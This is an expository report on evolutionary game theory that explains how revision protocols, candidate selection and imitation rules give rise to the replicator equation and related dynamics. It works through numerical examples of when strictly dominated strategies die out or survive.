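# Revision protocols and replicator dynamics: how the way agents sample strategies affects which ones persist

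## What is a revision protocol, and how does it produce population dynamics?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or fade in large populations whose members interact repeatedly. The biologist John Maynard Smith founded it in the 1970s to explain animal conflict. In that setting, an animal inherits its strategy, payoffs measure reproductive success, and a strategy spreads because its carriers leave more offspring. Sandholm's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007) describes how economists later applied the same mathematics to people, who can change their behaviour within a lifetime. The theory therefore needs a revision protocol, which is a rule for when and how an individual switches from one strategy to another.

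A strategy that always earns less than another dies out under some revision protocols, but under others a sizeable part of the population keeps playing it forever. Much of the difference comes from how agents select an alternative to consider, before they compare any payoffs.

### Population games

In a population game, a very large number of agents each play one strategy at a time from a finite list numbered 1 to n. The population state x = (x_1, ..., x_n) gives the fraction x_i of agents playing each strategy i, so the shares are non-negative and sum to one. An agent playing strategy i earns F_i(x), which depends on how common each strategy is but not on which agents play it. The average payoff is the sum of x_i F_i(x) over all strategies.

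Sandholm (2015) introduces the subject in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* with a standard example, commuting. Each driver picks a route, and the payoff is the negative of the travel time. The drivers' choices together determine every delay, though no single driver's choice noticeably affects traffic.

The simplest population games come from random matching, in which agents meet in pairs and play a two-player game. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. If a share x_C of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 2x_C on average. A defector earns 3x_C + (1 − x_C) = 1 + 2x_C, which is 1 more than a cooperator earns, whatever the value of x_C. The average payoff across the population is 1 + x_C, which falls from 2 when everybody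 cooperates to 1 when everybody defects.

A state of a population game is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by switching strategies alone, which means that every strategy in use earns at least as much as every other strategy. Universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Every population game with continuous payoffs has at least one Nash equilibrium, but this does not explain how a population would reach it. Assuming equilibrium from the start means assuming that agents understand the game and correctly foresee what others will do. Sandholm considers this too demanding when there are many players, and revision protocols assume much less about agents.

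### Strict domination, extinction and survival

Strategy i is strictly dominated by strategy j if F_i(x) < F_j(x) at every population state x, as cooperation is by defection in the prisoner's dilemma. This is a demanding condition, since a strategy that does badly at most states but beats its rivals at a few is not dominated. Domination by a mixture is broader. It means that a strategy earns less than some fixed random blend of other strategies at every state, even if no single one of them dominates it. In this report, "dominated" on its own never refers to domination by a mixture.

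Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics*, say that a strategy goes extinct if its share tends to zero as time goes to infinity, and survives otherwise. A surviving strategy's share may settle at 5 per cent, for example, or swing between 2 and 20 per cent for ever. The interesting starting points are states in which every strategy has some players, because a strategy that nobody plays at the outset may stay absent for reasons unrelated to its payoff.

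Game theorists usually assume that players avoid strictly dominated strategies. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics*, point out that this is the mildest requirement in the standard theory. An agent who knows that a strategy is dominated has no reason to play it, but they question whether agents in a large and complicated game would know. To recognise domination, an agent has to compare the payoffs of two strategies at every possible state, while an agent following a rule of thumb sees only the current payoffs.

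### From individual switches to population shares

Sandholm's evolutionary models assume that agents reconsider their strategy only occasionally, perhaps because the game is one of many things in their lives. The models also assume that when agents do reconsider, they respond to current conditions without forecasting. These assumptions support each other, since ignoring the future is a smaller mistake when everybody else changes slowly.

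Sandholm gives every agent a random alarm clock. The clocks run independently, and each rings R times per unit of time on average. The waiting time between rings has an exponential distribution, so the chance of a ring in the next instant doesn't depend on when the last one came. Each ring is a revision opportunity, at which an agent playing i switches to j with probability ρ_ij / R and otherwise keeps i. The switch rates ρ_ij make up the revision protocol and may depend on the current payoffs and shares. R only has to be large enough for the switching probabilities to add up to no more than one.

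Protocols differ in how much an agent must know. Some require only one payoff, either the agent's own or that of the strategy under consideration. Others require both, and some require the population's average payoff, which Sandholm thinks is too much to expect in typical applications. The formalism also has a biological interpretation, in which a clock ring marks an individual's death and a switch is that individual's replacement by another's offspring.

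The equation for the shares follows from counting. Suppose there are N agents at state x, and consider a short time dt.

The clocks ring about N R dt times in all, and a fraction x_i of the rings goes to players of strategy i. Each of those rings leads to a switch to j with probability ρ_ij / R. The expected number of switches from i to j is therefore N x_i ρ_ij dt. R has cancelled, so the speed of the clocks does not affect the result. Adding up the arrivals at strategy i, subtracting the departures, and dividing by N dt gives

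dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j ρ_ji − x_i Σ_j ρ_ij

This is the mean dynamic. The first sum is the inflow to strategy i and the second term is the outflow. Every player who leaves one strategy joins another, so the rates of change sum to zero and the shares still sum to one. A strategy with no players has no outflow, which keeps its share from turning negative.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a revising agent looks at a randomly chosen member of the population and copies that person's strategy at a rate equal to the payoff gain, if there is one. Defectors never switch. A cooperator samples a defector with probability x_D, and the gain from switching is always 1, so ρ_CD = x_D. The mean dynamic is dx_C/dt = −x_C x_D. From an even split, the share of cooperators initially falls at a rate of 0.25 per unit of time. It is 27 per cent after one unit and 0.7 per cent after five. It tends to zero but never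 reaches it in finite time, so cooperation goes extinct only in the limit.

A rest point of the mean dynamic is a state at which no strategy's share is changing, and it need not be a Nash equilibrium. If everyone cooperates, agents following the copying rule have no defector to copy, so the shares stay the same even though a lone defector would earn 3 instead of 2. If the agents instead picked from a list of both strategies, some would find defection and the shares would change.

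Hofbauer and Sandholm give a simple argument linking rest points to the survival of dominated strategies. When the shares settle, payoffs settle too, and agents who respond to payoffs even crudely end up with strategies that are currently best. A strictly dominated strategy is never best, so if a dynamic's only rest points are Nash equilibria, such a strategy can survive only while the shares keep changing. The argument does not apply to protocols under which agents keep switching between strategies that earn the same, because the inflow and outflow of a strategy can then balance at a state that is not a Nash equilibrium.

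### When the equation describes a finite population

The mean dynamic describes expected changes in strategy shares, while a real population has finitely many agents who revise at random times. In a population of N agents, one switch changes a strategy's share by only 1/N. When N is large, many agents revise within any short interval while facing nearly the same state, so by a law of large numbers the randomness in individual revisions averages out.

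Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, put a number on this. Fix a time horizon T and a tolerance ε, and ask how likely it is that any strategy's share strays from the solution of the differential equation by ε or more at any time up to T. For large enough N they prove that

probability of straying ≤ 2m exp(−ε² c N)

For a single population, m is the number of strategies less one, and c is a positive constant that does not depend on N. The bound falls exponentially as the population grows, so if the exponential factor is 0.1 at some N, it is 0.01 at 2N. In their basic model, one agent revises every 1/N units of time, and they show that the result also holds when agents revise at independent random times.

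*An Introduction to ABED* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2018) presents a program that simulates each agent separately. In one example, pairs of agents play a Hawk-Dove game whose mean dynamic has a rest point with half the population on each strategy. The share of hawks fluctuated around one half with a standard deviation of 0.113 in a population of 20, 0.037 in a population of 200 and 0.011 in a population of 2,000. These values are close to the theoretical 1/(2√N), so making the population a hundred times larger reduces the fluctuations to about a tenth of their size.

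The approximation's most important limit is its time horizon. The constant c in the bound shrinks exponentially as T grows, and no version of the theorem covers infinite time. Over a long enough time, a finite population can do things that the equation rules out. If the agents only imitate, a strategy that loses its last player is gone for good. Benaïm and Weibull show that if, in addition, every strategy used by some but not all players has some chance of losing a player, the population ends up on a single strategy with probability one and stays there. This holds for any game, including those in which all strategies coexist forever under the equation. Kehagias (2025), in *Markov Chains of Evolutionary Games with a Small Number of Players*, analyzes such cases for rock-paper-scissors with between 3 and 75 players who copy one of the current top earners. In each case, the only states the population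 can never leave are those where all players use the same strategy.

If every switch rate is always positive, the population instead visits every possible state again and again, so a strategy that goes extinct in the equation keeps coming back.

Benaïm and Weibull find that the expected time before a random departure from a state or cycle that attracts the equation's solutions grows at least exponentially with N. For large populations, they consider such departures mostly a logical possibility. Extinction and survival, as defined above, are properties of the differential equation, so they describe a large population over a long but not unlimited time.

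The protocol must also be continuous, so that small changes in the state produce small changes in the switch rates. If everybody who revises picks the currently best strategy, the switch rates jump when the best strategy changes. Benaïm and Weibull's theorem doesn't cover such rules, though Roth and Sandholm extended the approximation to them in 2013. Finally, not too many agents may revise at once. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Mean Dynamics*, a chapter of their online textbook, require each agent's chance of revising in any one round to be low. If half the population responds to the same state at the same moment, the strategy shares change abruptly, and the equation's smooth path approximates them poorly.

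### Candidate selection and adoption

Changing the protocol can reverse the outcome of a game. *Mean Dynamics* gives an example with two strategies, A and B. Two A players who meet get 1 each, two B players get 2 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. At the start, 700 agents play A and 300 play B, so A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.6.

Suppose first that a revising agent looks at one random member of the population and copies that member's strategy if it earns more than the agent's own. B loses players from the start, and everyone ends up playing A.

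If a revising agent chooses directly between the two strategies, with probabilities proportional to their payoffs, it picks B with probability 0.6/1.3, or about 46 per cent. Although B has the lower payoff, this probability is well above its current share of 30 per cent, so B gains players. Its payoff rises as it spreads, and it takes over the population.

These two rules differ both in how an agent comes to look at a strategy and in what the agent does with the payoffs, so the example does not show which difference is responsible. To separate them, Mertikopoulos and Viossat write the switch rate as a product:

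ρ_ij = p_ij × r_ij

The selection probability p_ij is the chance that a revising agent who plays i considers j. The adoption rate r_ij governs whether the agent then switches to j, and it normally depends on payoffs. Izquierdo and colleagues add a stage between selection and adoption, in which the agent learns j's payoff. This stage is unnecessary if agents already know the current payoffs.

If an agent meets a random member of a large population, that member plays j with probability x_j, so p_ij = x_j. Mertikopoulos and Viossat call this fair selection, and it is the natural benchmark. Any other method can be compared with it by writing p_ij = λ_ij x_j, where λ_ij is the selection multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means that agents playing i consider j twice as often as they would under fair selection.

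Consider a population with three strategies, whose shares are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and whose payoffs are (1, 2, 3). The more common a strategy is, the lower its payoff. The adoption rate equals the payoff gain, or zero if there is no gain, so r_12 = 1, r_13 = 2 and r_23 = 1, and nobody moves to a strategy that earns less. Agents select a candidate strategy either in proportion to the shares or by drawing from a list of all three with probability 1/3 each.

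| | Candidates met in proportion to shares | Each strategy drawn with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate from 1 to 2 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 |
| Switch rate from 1 to 3 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 1/3 × 2 = 0.67 |
| Switch rate from 2 to 3 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 |
| Flow from 1 to 2 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Flow from 1 to 3 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Flow from 2 to 3 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.10 |
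| Change in x_1 | −0.30 | −0.60 |
| Change in x_2 | 0.18 − 0.03 = +0.15 | 0.20 − 0.10 = +0.10 |
| Change in x_3 | 0.12 + 0.03 = +0.15 | 0.40 + 0.10 = +0.50 |

The payoffs and the adoption rule are the same in both columns, so the selection step accounts for the whole difference. Strategy 1 loses players twice as fast when agents draw from the list, but speed explains only part of the difference. Strategies 2 and 3 gain equally with chance meetings, while strategy 3 gains five times as much as strategy 2 with the list. Strategy 2 loses more players to strategy 3 with the list than with chance meetings, and gains few extra ones from strategy 1.

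Dividing each change by the strategy's share gives its per-capita growth rate, a better measure of how the strategy is doing for its size. With chance meetings the three rates are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Each equals the strategy's payoff minus the average payoff of 1.5, as in the replicator equation, the best-known dynamic in the field. With the list the rates are −1, 0.33 and 5. Strategy 3 has a selection multiplier of 1/3 divided by its share of 0.1, or 3.3. At a share of 1 per cent the multiplier would be 33. Drawing from a list, which is the selection step of the Smith dynamic, therefore helps strategies more the rarer they are, whatever they earn.

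Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents playing rock-paper-scissors, with a payoff of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, starting from 800 players of rock and 100 of each other strategy. Agents switched only to strategies with higher payoffs, with a probability proportional to the gain. At first, each revising agent took its candidate strategy from a random member of the population, and the shares of the three strategies moved in wide cycles. Midway through the run, the experimenters changed only how agents chose candidates, having them draw from the list of strategies instead. The cycles soon became much smaller but did not disappear. The run shows that the way agents choose candidates affects how widely the shares swing, but it does not test whether dominated strategies survive, because rock-paper-scissors has none.

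## Which individual rules lead to the replicator equation?

The replicator equation sets each strategy's per-capita growth rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff, F̄:

dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i − F̄)

A strategy gains players when it earns more than the average payoff and loses them when it earns less. A strategy with no players stays at zero, because its rate of change is proportional to x_i. Adding a constant to everyone's payoff changes nothing, since F_i and F̄ rise by the same amount. Doubling all payoffs sends the population along the same path twice as fast.

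### The biological origin

Taylor and Jonker introduced the replicator equation in 1978 to describe how each strategy's share of the population changes over time. Maynard Smith had earlier described the outcome of natural selection with a static condition, that a small group of mutants cannot invade the population. Sandholm traces the equation's name to Schuster and Sigmund, who followed Richard Dawkins in using the term "replicator" and saw that ecologists and geneticists had long studied closely related equations.

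The biological derivation is short. Let n_i be the number of animals with strategy i, and suppose that they pass the strategy on unchanged. If births minus deaths come to F_i per animal per unit of time, then

dn_i/dt = n_i F_i

The total number of animals grows at the per-capita rate F̄. A share's growth rate is the growth rate of its numerator minus that of its denominator, so x_i grows at the rate F_i − F̄. No animal makes a decision, and the total population may grow or shrink.

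Economists at first kept the biological reading of the equation, in which agents are born to play a fixed strategy. They later found that copying successful others can lead to the same equation. In biology, every parent reproduces, so a strategy's offspring are automatically proportional to the number of its carriers. For imitators, the corresponding assumption is fair selection, meaning that people consider each strategy in proportion to the number who use it. Whether this holds depends on whom people meet and notice. Mertikopoulos and Viossat think the usual properties of imitation models are partly an artefact of this biological history.

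### Three imitation protocols

Three protocols that lead to the replicator equation use fair selection, in which an agent meets a single role model at random. They differ only in the adoption rate r_ij.

Under imitation of success, the agent copies the role model at the rate K + F_j, where the constant K is large enough to keep the rate positive at every state. The switch rate is therefore ρ_ij = x_j (K + F_j), and the mean dynamic becomes

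inflow to i = Σ_j x_j x_i (K + F_i) = x_i (K + F_i)

outflow from i = x_i Σ_j x_j (K + F_j) = x_i (K + F̄)

inflow − outflow = x_i (F_i − F̄)

The inflow simplifies because the shares x_j sum to one. In the outflow, the payoffs of all possible role models average out to F̄.

Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, only the agent's own payoff matters. An agent playing i copies whomever it meets at the rate K − F_i, with K now larger than any payoff, so agents who earn little switch often. Then

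inflow to i = Σ_j x_j x_i (K − F_j) = x_i (K − F̄)

outflow from i = x_i (K − F_i) Σ_j x_j = x_i (K − F_i)

inflow − outflow = x_i (F_i − F̄)

Pairwise proportional imitation, which *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025) credits to Helbing (1992), is the copying rule of the earlier prisoner's dilemma example. Its adoption rate is r_ij = [F_j − F_i]_+, where the subscript + turns a negative difference into zero. Here it is easier to combine inflow and outflow from the start:

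inflow − outflow = x_i Σ_j x_j ([F_i − F_j]_+ − [F_j − F_i]_+)

= x_i Σ_j x_j (F_i − F_j)

= x_i (F_i − F̄)

The second line follows because one of the two brackets is always zero and their difference is F_i − F_j in either case.

The table applies the protocols to the earlier example, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and payoffs of 1, 2 and 3. K is 0 for imitation of success and 4 for imitation driven by dissatisfaction.

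| Flow of agents | Imitation of success | Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | Pairwise proportional imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| From 2 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0 |
| From 1 to 3 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| From 3 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| From 3 to 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
| All switches | 0.93 | 1.23 | 0.33 |

Each protocol moves a net 0.18 from strategy 1 to strategy 2, 0.12 from 1 to 3, and 0.03 from 2 to 3. In general, the net flow from i to j under fair selection is x_i x_j (r_ij − r_ji), and for all three protocols r_ij − r_ji equals F_j − F_i. Any adoption rule with this property gives the replicator equation. If r_ij − r_ji is instead a constant c times the payoff gap, the population follows the same path at c times the speed.

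The gross flows differ widely between the rules. About a third of switches under imitation of success lead to a strategy that earns less, as do 37 per cent under imitation driven by dissatisfaction. Pairwise proportional imitation allows none. The difference is largest when all strategies earn the same. If two strategies both pay 1 and have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, agents under imitation of success with K = 0 switch in each direction at a rate of 0.09, and the shares stay constant only because these flows cancel. Under pairwise proportional imitation, nobody switches. If agents chose their role models unfairly, the flows under imitation of success would no longer cancel, and the shares would drift even though payoffs were equal. This is one way dominated strategies can survive among imitators.

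### Variants with the same paths

Some rules change only the speed. Sandholm considers an agent who copies a random role model with probability proportional to the role model's payoff and, after declining, draws another until it copies someone. If payoffs are positive, the agent ends up with strategy j with probability x_j F_j / F̄, and the mean dynamic is

dx_i/dt = x_i F_i / F̄ − x_i = x_i (F_i − F̄) / F̄

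This is the Maynard Smith replicator dynamic. In a single population, it follows the same paths as the replicator equation but moves faster when the average payoff is low. In games between several populations, each with its own average payoff, the two equations can lead to different outcomes.

*The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) derives the Maynard Smith version of the replicator equation from a simplified model of honeybees looking for a nest. Each scout dances to advertise the site it has visited, and dances longer for a better site. The other bees fly to the site advertised by the first dance they come across. Better sites therefore get more dancing time and more recruits, even though no bee compares two sites.

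The replicator equation can also describe one individual. In a learning rule named after the economist John Cross, a learner chooses action i with probability x_i and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The learner then raises the probability of the chosen action by the reward times one minus that probability, and lowers every other probability by the reward times its current value. The expected change in x_i is

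x_i F_i (1 − x_i) − Σ_{j≠i} x_j F_j x_i = x_i (F_i − F̄)

Soma and colleagues conclude that an infinite population using imitation of success changes exactly as such a learner does on average.

### Schlag's case for proportional imitation

These derivations begin with a rule and do not explain why anybody would use it. *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1996) instead looks for the best rule for an agent who knows very little. In each round, every member of a finite population picks an action and receives a random payoff between a known minimum a and maximum b. Each then sees the action and payoff of one other member. Agents forget earlier rounds and do not know which action is best. Any agent i is as likely to observe agent j as j is to observe i.

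Schlag calls a rule improving if it never lowers an agent's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions and whatever the others are doing. Such a rule must be imitative. An action that the agent has not just used or observed might be the worst one available, so switching to it is never safe. Schlag then proves that an imitative rule is improving exactly when it satisfies a linear condition. If one agent earned u with action i and another earned v with action j, then

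P(i-player switches to j) − P(j-player switches to i) = σ_ij (v − u)

where σ_ij is a constant between 0 and 1/(b − a) for that pair of actions. If the constant is the same for all pairs, this is the condition that the three protocols satisfy, applied to the payoffs that agents happen to receive.

Linearity matters because agents see single payoffs but care about the average payoff. The obvious rule of copying anyone who did better fails for this reason. Suppose a safe action always pays 3, and a risky one pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so it averages 4. When a safe player and a risky player observe each other, the safe player switches 40 per cent of the time and the risky player 60 per cent. In a large population using this rule, everyone ends up with the safe action, even though it pays less on average.

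Now suppose that each player copies the other, if the other earned more, with probability equal to the payoff gap divided by 10. The safe player switches with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the risky player with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The difference of 0.10 is a tenth of the gap in average payoffs, and it favours the risky action, which pays more on average.

The improving rules with the largest possible constant, 1/(b − a), raise expected payoffs fastest in every situation. Among these, Schlag favours proportional imitation because it alone never copies somebody who did worse. It also leads to the fewest switches and keeps the population's average payoff least variable. Another of these rules, imitation driven by dissatisfaction, needs less information, because an agent who earned u copies the other with probability (b − u)/(b − a), whatever the other earned. Schlag notes that Björnerstedt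 and Weibull (1996), in *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation*, use a variant of this rule, although their agents know average payoffs rather than single draws.

If everyone in a large population uses proportional imitation and observes others at random, the strategies' shares follow a discrete-time version of the replicator equation. Each round, the share x_i of strategy i changes by x_i (F_i − F̄)/(b − a).

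Schlag's result depends on what agents know. An agent who could see the average payoffs of their own action and the observed one would do best by copying whenever the observed action is better, and one who knew every action's average payoff would choose the best. Schlag shows in the follow-up *Which one should I imitate?* that no rule is best in every situation when agents observe two people instead of one. The criterion also rules out any rule that does badly in some situation, however unlikely, and an agent with some prior knowledge of the payoffs might reasonably accept that risk.

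### Derivations from finite populations

Many derivations of the replicator equation assume that agents compare average payoffs, as if each had played many games before considering a switch. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, drops this assumption. Each of M agents plays one game against a random opponent. At each step, a random agent compares its payoff with that of another random agent. If the other earned more, the agent copies the other's strategy with probability equal to the payoff difference divided by the largest possible difference, Δ.

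As M grows, the share of strategy A follows the replicator equation at 1/Δ times the usual speed. Luck in individual games cancels out because the net flow between two strategies is an average of payoff differences over all the pairs of agents who might meet, which equals the difference between the strategies' average payoffs. Fontanari's proof also covers games with more than two players.

An earlier paper by Mertikopoulos and Viossat, *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (2014), examines shocks that do not cancel out. Imitation of success gives the replicator equation when there are no shocks, but with these shocks it gives a random process that differs from the one Fudenberg and Harris derived from a biological model in 1992. The biological and imitative derivations therefore agree only when payoffs are free of such shocks.

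Agents can even copy lower earners and still follow the replicator equation. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, simulates people who defend democratic institutions, disrupt them, or refuse to punish the disruptors. The update rule comes from Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005). An agent playing i who meets a j-player switches with probability

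1/2 + (w/2) (F_j − F_i)/Δ

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how much payoffs matter. Two agents with equal payoffs copy each other half the time. Subtracting the probability of the reverse switch removes the 1/2 and leaves w (F_j − F_i)/Δ, which is linear in the payoff gap. Topaz uses w = 1 and Δ = 3.5, so a round in which 1,000 agents make 1,000 updates corresponds to 1/3.5, or about 0.29, units of time in the replicator equation.

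Morandotti and Orlando (2025), in *Replicator Dynamics as the Large Population Limit of a Discrete Moran Process*, start instead from a Moran process, in which one agent at a time reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random agent. They set fitness to 1 − w + wF_i, where w is the strength of selection. In the limit as the time step τ tends to zero, the shares follow the replicator equation if the population size N grows like τ^(−α) and w shrinks like τ^β, with α + β = 1 and α greater than 1/2.

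Simple estimates explain both conditions. One birth changes a share by 1/N, and selection changes the odds by an amount of order w. With 1/τ steps per unit of time, selection moves the shares at a speed of order w/(Nτ), which stays finite and nonzero only if α + β = 1. Chance adds a variance of order 1/(N²τ), which disappears only if α exceeds 1/2. With α = 3/4 and a million agents, w is about 0.01 and a unit of time contains about 100 million births, so chance typically moves a share by less than one percentage point per unit of time. Weak selection also brings average fitness close to 1, so the limit is the standard replicator equation and not the Maynard Smith version.

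### Why the Fermi rule gives a different equation

Many simulations use the Fermi rule, under which an agent playing i copies a random role model playing j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β (F_j − F_i)))

The parameter β sets how sensitive agents are to payoffs. At β = 0 they copy half the time regardless of payoffs, and at very large β they copy almost every better earner and almost no worse one. Subtracting the probability of the reverse switch gives tanh(β (F_j − F_i)/2). This function is nearly a straight line for small payoff gaps, but it levels off at 1 for large ones. The mean dynamic is

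dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j tanh(β (F_i − F_j)/2)

A payoff gap of 2 therefore produces less than twice the net flow of a gap of 1, and the sum no longer reduces to F_i − F̄. With β = 1 and the shares and payoffs in the table, the per-capita growth rates of the three strategies are −0.21, 0.23 and 0.60 under the Fermi rule, compared with −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 under the replicator equation. Strategy 3 grows 2.6 times as fast as strategy 2 under the Fermi rule and three times as fast under the replicator equation, so the two equations move the population in different directions as well as at different speeds.

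Fermi imitation approximates the replicator equation when β is small, because tanh is then almost linear. The two also follow the same paths in two-strategy games with a constant payoff difference, such as the earlier prisoner's dilemma. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) points out that in such games, payoff parameters other than this difference have no effect on Fermi imitation.

The Fermi rule still gives the higher-earning of any two strategies the higher per-capita growth rate if agents know average payoffs, but it may not if they use payoffs from single games. In the example of the safe and risky actions, the risky action earns more on average, but with β = 1 risky players are more likely to copy safe ones than the reverse, by a margin of 0.14. With β = 0.1, safe players are more likely to copy risky ones, by a margin of 0.05.

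*Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) analyses the extreme case, in which agents copy anyone who did better in a single game. Under this rule, the population's average payoff need not rise, and a Nash equilibrium need not be a rest point. The shares stop changing when as many agents adopt each strategy as abandon it, even if the surviving strategies have different average payoffs.

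## Why do dominated strategies die out under the replicator equation, and how far does the result reach?

Under the replicator equation, a strictly dominated strategy dies out from every starting point where every strategy has some players. Akin proved this in 1980. The proof takes a few lines and uses only the ratio of two shares.

### The log-ratio proof

Suppose strategy j strictly dominates strategy i. The logarithm of x_i/x_j is ln x_i − ln x_j, so it changes at a rate equal to the difference between the two per-capita growth rates:

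d/dt ln(x_i/x_j) = (F_i − F̄) − (F_j − F̄) = F_i − F_j

The average payoff cancels from the growth rate of the ratio x_i/x_j, so other strategies affect the ratio only through F_i and F_j. Because strategy j strictly dominates strategy i, the gap F_j − F_i is positive at every state. Payoffs are continuous and the set of population states is closed and bounded, so the gap has a positive minimum ε. The ratio therefore falls at least as fast as e^(−εt). Since x_j is at most one, x_i is never larger than the ratio and also tends to zero.

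With a constant payoff gap of 0.1, the ratio of the dominated strategy's share to the dominating strategy's share falls to e^(−5), or about 0.7 per cent, of its starting value after 50 time units. If there are only two strategies and 99 per cent of the population starts on the dominated one, its share falls to 40 per cent after 50 units and to less than half a per cent after 100.

A dominated strategy may gain players for a while. Suppose three strategies earn 1, 2 and 2.1 at every state, and start with shares of 90, 5 and 5 per cent. The third strategy dominates the second, but the second earns far more than the initial average of 1.1. Its share rises to 36 per cent after about 4.7 time units, as players leave the first strategy, and then falls to 0.7 per cent by time 50. The ratio of the second strategy's share to the third's falls throughout.

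### Other imitative dynamics

The proof works whenever the better of two strategies has the higher per-capita growth rate at every state, even if growth rates do not equal F_i − F̄. Dynamics with this property are called monotone. Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, credits the general result to Nachbar (1990), with extensions by Samuelson and Zhang (1992). If g_i is the per-capita growth rate of strategy i, the log-ratio changes at the rate g_i − g_j. When j strictly dominates i, the same continuity argument shows that this difference stays below some negative number.

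Fair selection combined with a monotone adoption rule always produces this ordering. The net flow from k to i is then x_i x_k (r_ki − r_ik). Summing over k and dividing by x_i gives

g_i = Σ_k x_k (r_ki − r_ik)

Each bracket is the adoption rate from k to i minus the reverse rate. Adoption is monotone if, for every k, this difference is larger for a strategy that earns more. So if F_i < F_j, every bracket in the sum for g_i is smaller than the matching bracket in the sum for g_j. The weights x_k are the same in both sums, so g_i < g_j.

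The Fermi rule is monotone in this sense when agents know average payoffs, so dominated strategies die out under it too. With two strategies, β = 1 and a constant payoff gap of 0.1, the log-ratio of the dominated strategy's share to the other's falls by about 0.05 per unit of time, so extinction takes about twice as long as under the replicator equation.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat stress that the ordering depends on both the selection step and adoption. If selection is unfair, the brackets become λ_ki r_ki − λ_ik r_ik, and the multipliers can outweigh the payoffs. For example, under imitation of success with K = 0, a strategy's per-capita inflow equals its payoff times its multiplier. If i earns 1.9 with a multiplier of 1.2, and j earns 2 with a multiplier of 1, the inflows are 2.28 and 2. If players abandon both strategies at the same rate, i grows faster than j even though it earns less.

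The result also requires adoption to be monotone in average payoffs. The rule of copying anyone who has just done better does not meet this requirement. In the earlier example, the safe action takes over under this rule even with fair selection, although it is strictly dominated on average.

### Strategies dominated only by a mixture

Sometimes no single strategy dominates i, but a mixture of others does. Suppose the weather alternates between wet and dry, with equal time in each. Strategy 1 earns 9 in wet weather and 1 in dry weather, strategy 2 earns 1 in wet weather and 9 in dry weather, and strategy 3 always earns 4.5. Neither of the first two dominates strategy 3, but an equal mixture of them earns 5 in any weather.

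Under the replicator equation, strategy 3 still goes extinct. Its log-share minus the average log-share of the other two changes at the rate 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. Because that average is never positive, ln x_3 must tend to minus infinity.

This argument averages growth rates across strategies, so it relies on those rates being linear in payoffs. Suppose instead that strategy i's per-capita growth rate is √F_i minus the population average of these square roots. The dynamic is still monotone. Over a full weather cycle, √F_i averages (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for strategies 1 and 2 but √4.5 ≈ 2.12 for strategy 3, so strategy 3 takes over the population. The square root flattens out at high values, so a strategy gains less from a good period than it loses in an equally bad one, which favors steady payoffs.

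In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) prove that every strictly dominated strategy goes extinct if the dynamic is convex monotone, even when only a mixture dominates the strategy. A dynamic is convex monotone if any mixture that earns more than a pure strategy also has a higher growth rate, where a mixture's growth rate is the weighted average of its components' rates. The condition is also essentially necessary, because if growth rates depend only on current payoffs and violate it, there are games in which a dominated strategy survives from a large set of starting points.

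Their counterexample adds a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors, and the fluctuations come from the population itself rather than from a changing environment. In one version that meets their conditions, a draw earns 4, a win 9 and a loss 0.25. The fourth strategy earns 4.1 against each of the other three and 0 against itself, while the others earn 1 against it. An equal mixture of the first three earns 4.42 against each of them and 1 against the fourth, so it dominates the fourth strategy.

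Under the replicator equation, the cycles of rock, paper and scissors shrink towards equal shares, where the fourth strategy earns less than average and dies out. With the square root, the cycles stay wide from some starting points, and for long stretches almost nobody plays two of the three original strategies. When nearly everyone plays rock, the fourth strategy earns 4.1 against rock while rock earns 4 against itself, so the fourth strategy gains players until it reaches about 9 per cent. Paper then takes over from rock, and the same thing happens again.

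Viossat adds the symmetric result for concave monotone dynamics, under which a strategy that earns more than a mixture also grows faster. These dynamics eliminate mixtures that a single strategy dominates. A mixture is eliminated if the smallest share among its components tends to zero. The table shows what each class of dynamics guarantees when growth rates are f(F_i) minus the average of f.

| Class | Shape of f | Goes extinct for certain |
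|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Increasing | Strategies dominated by another strategy |
| Convex monotone | Increasing and convex | The above, and strategies dominated by a mixture |
| Concave monotone | Increasing and concave | Strategies and mixtures dominated by a strategy |
| Aggregate monotone | Increasing and linear | All of the above, and mixtures dominated by a mixture |

The last row is the replicator equation, possibly at a different speed. Viossat proves that none of the shape requirements can be dropped.

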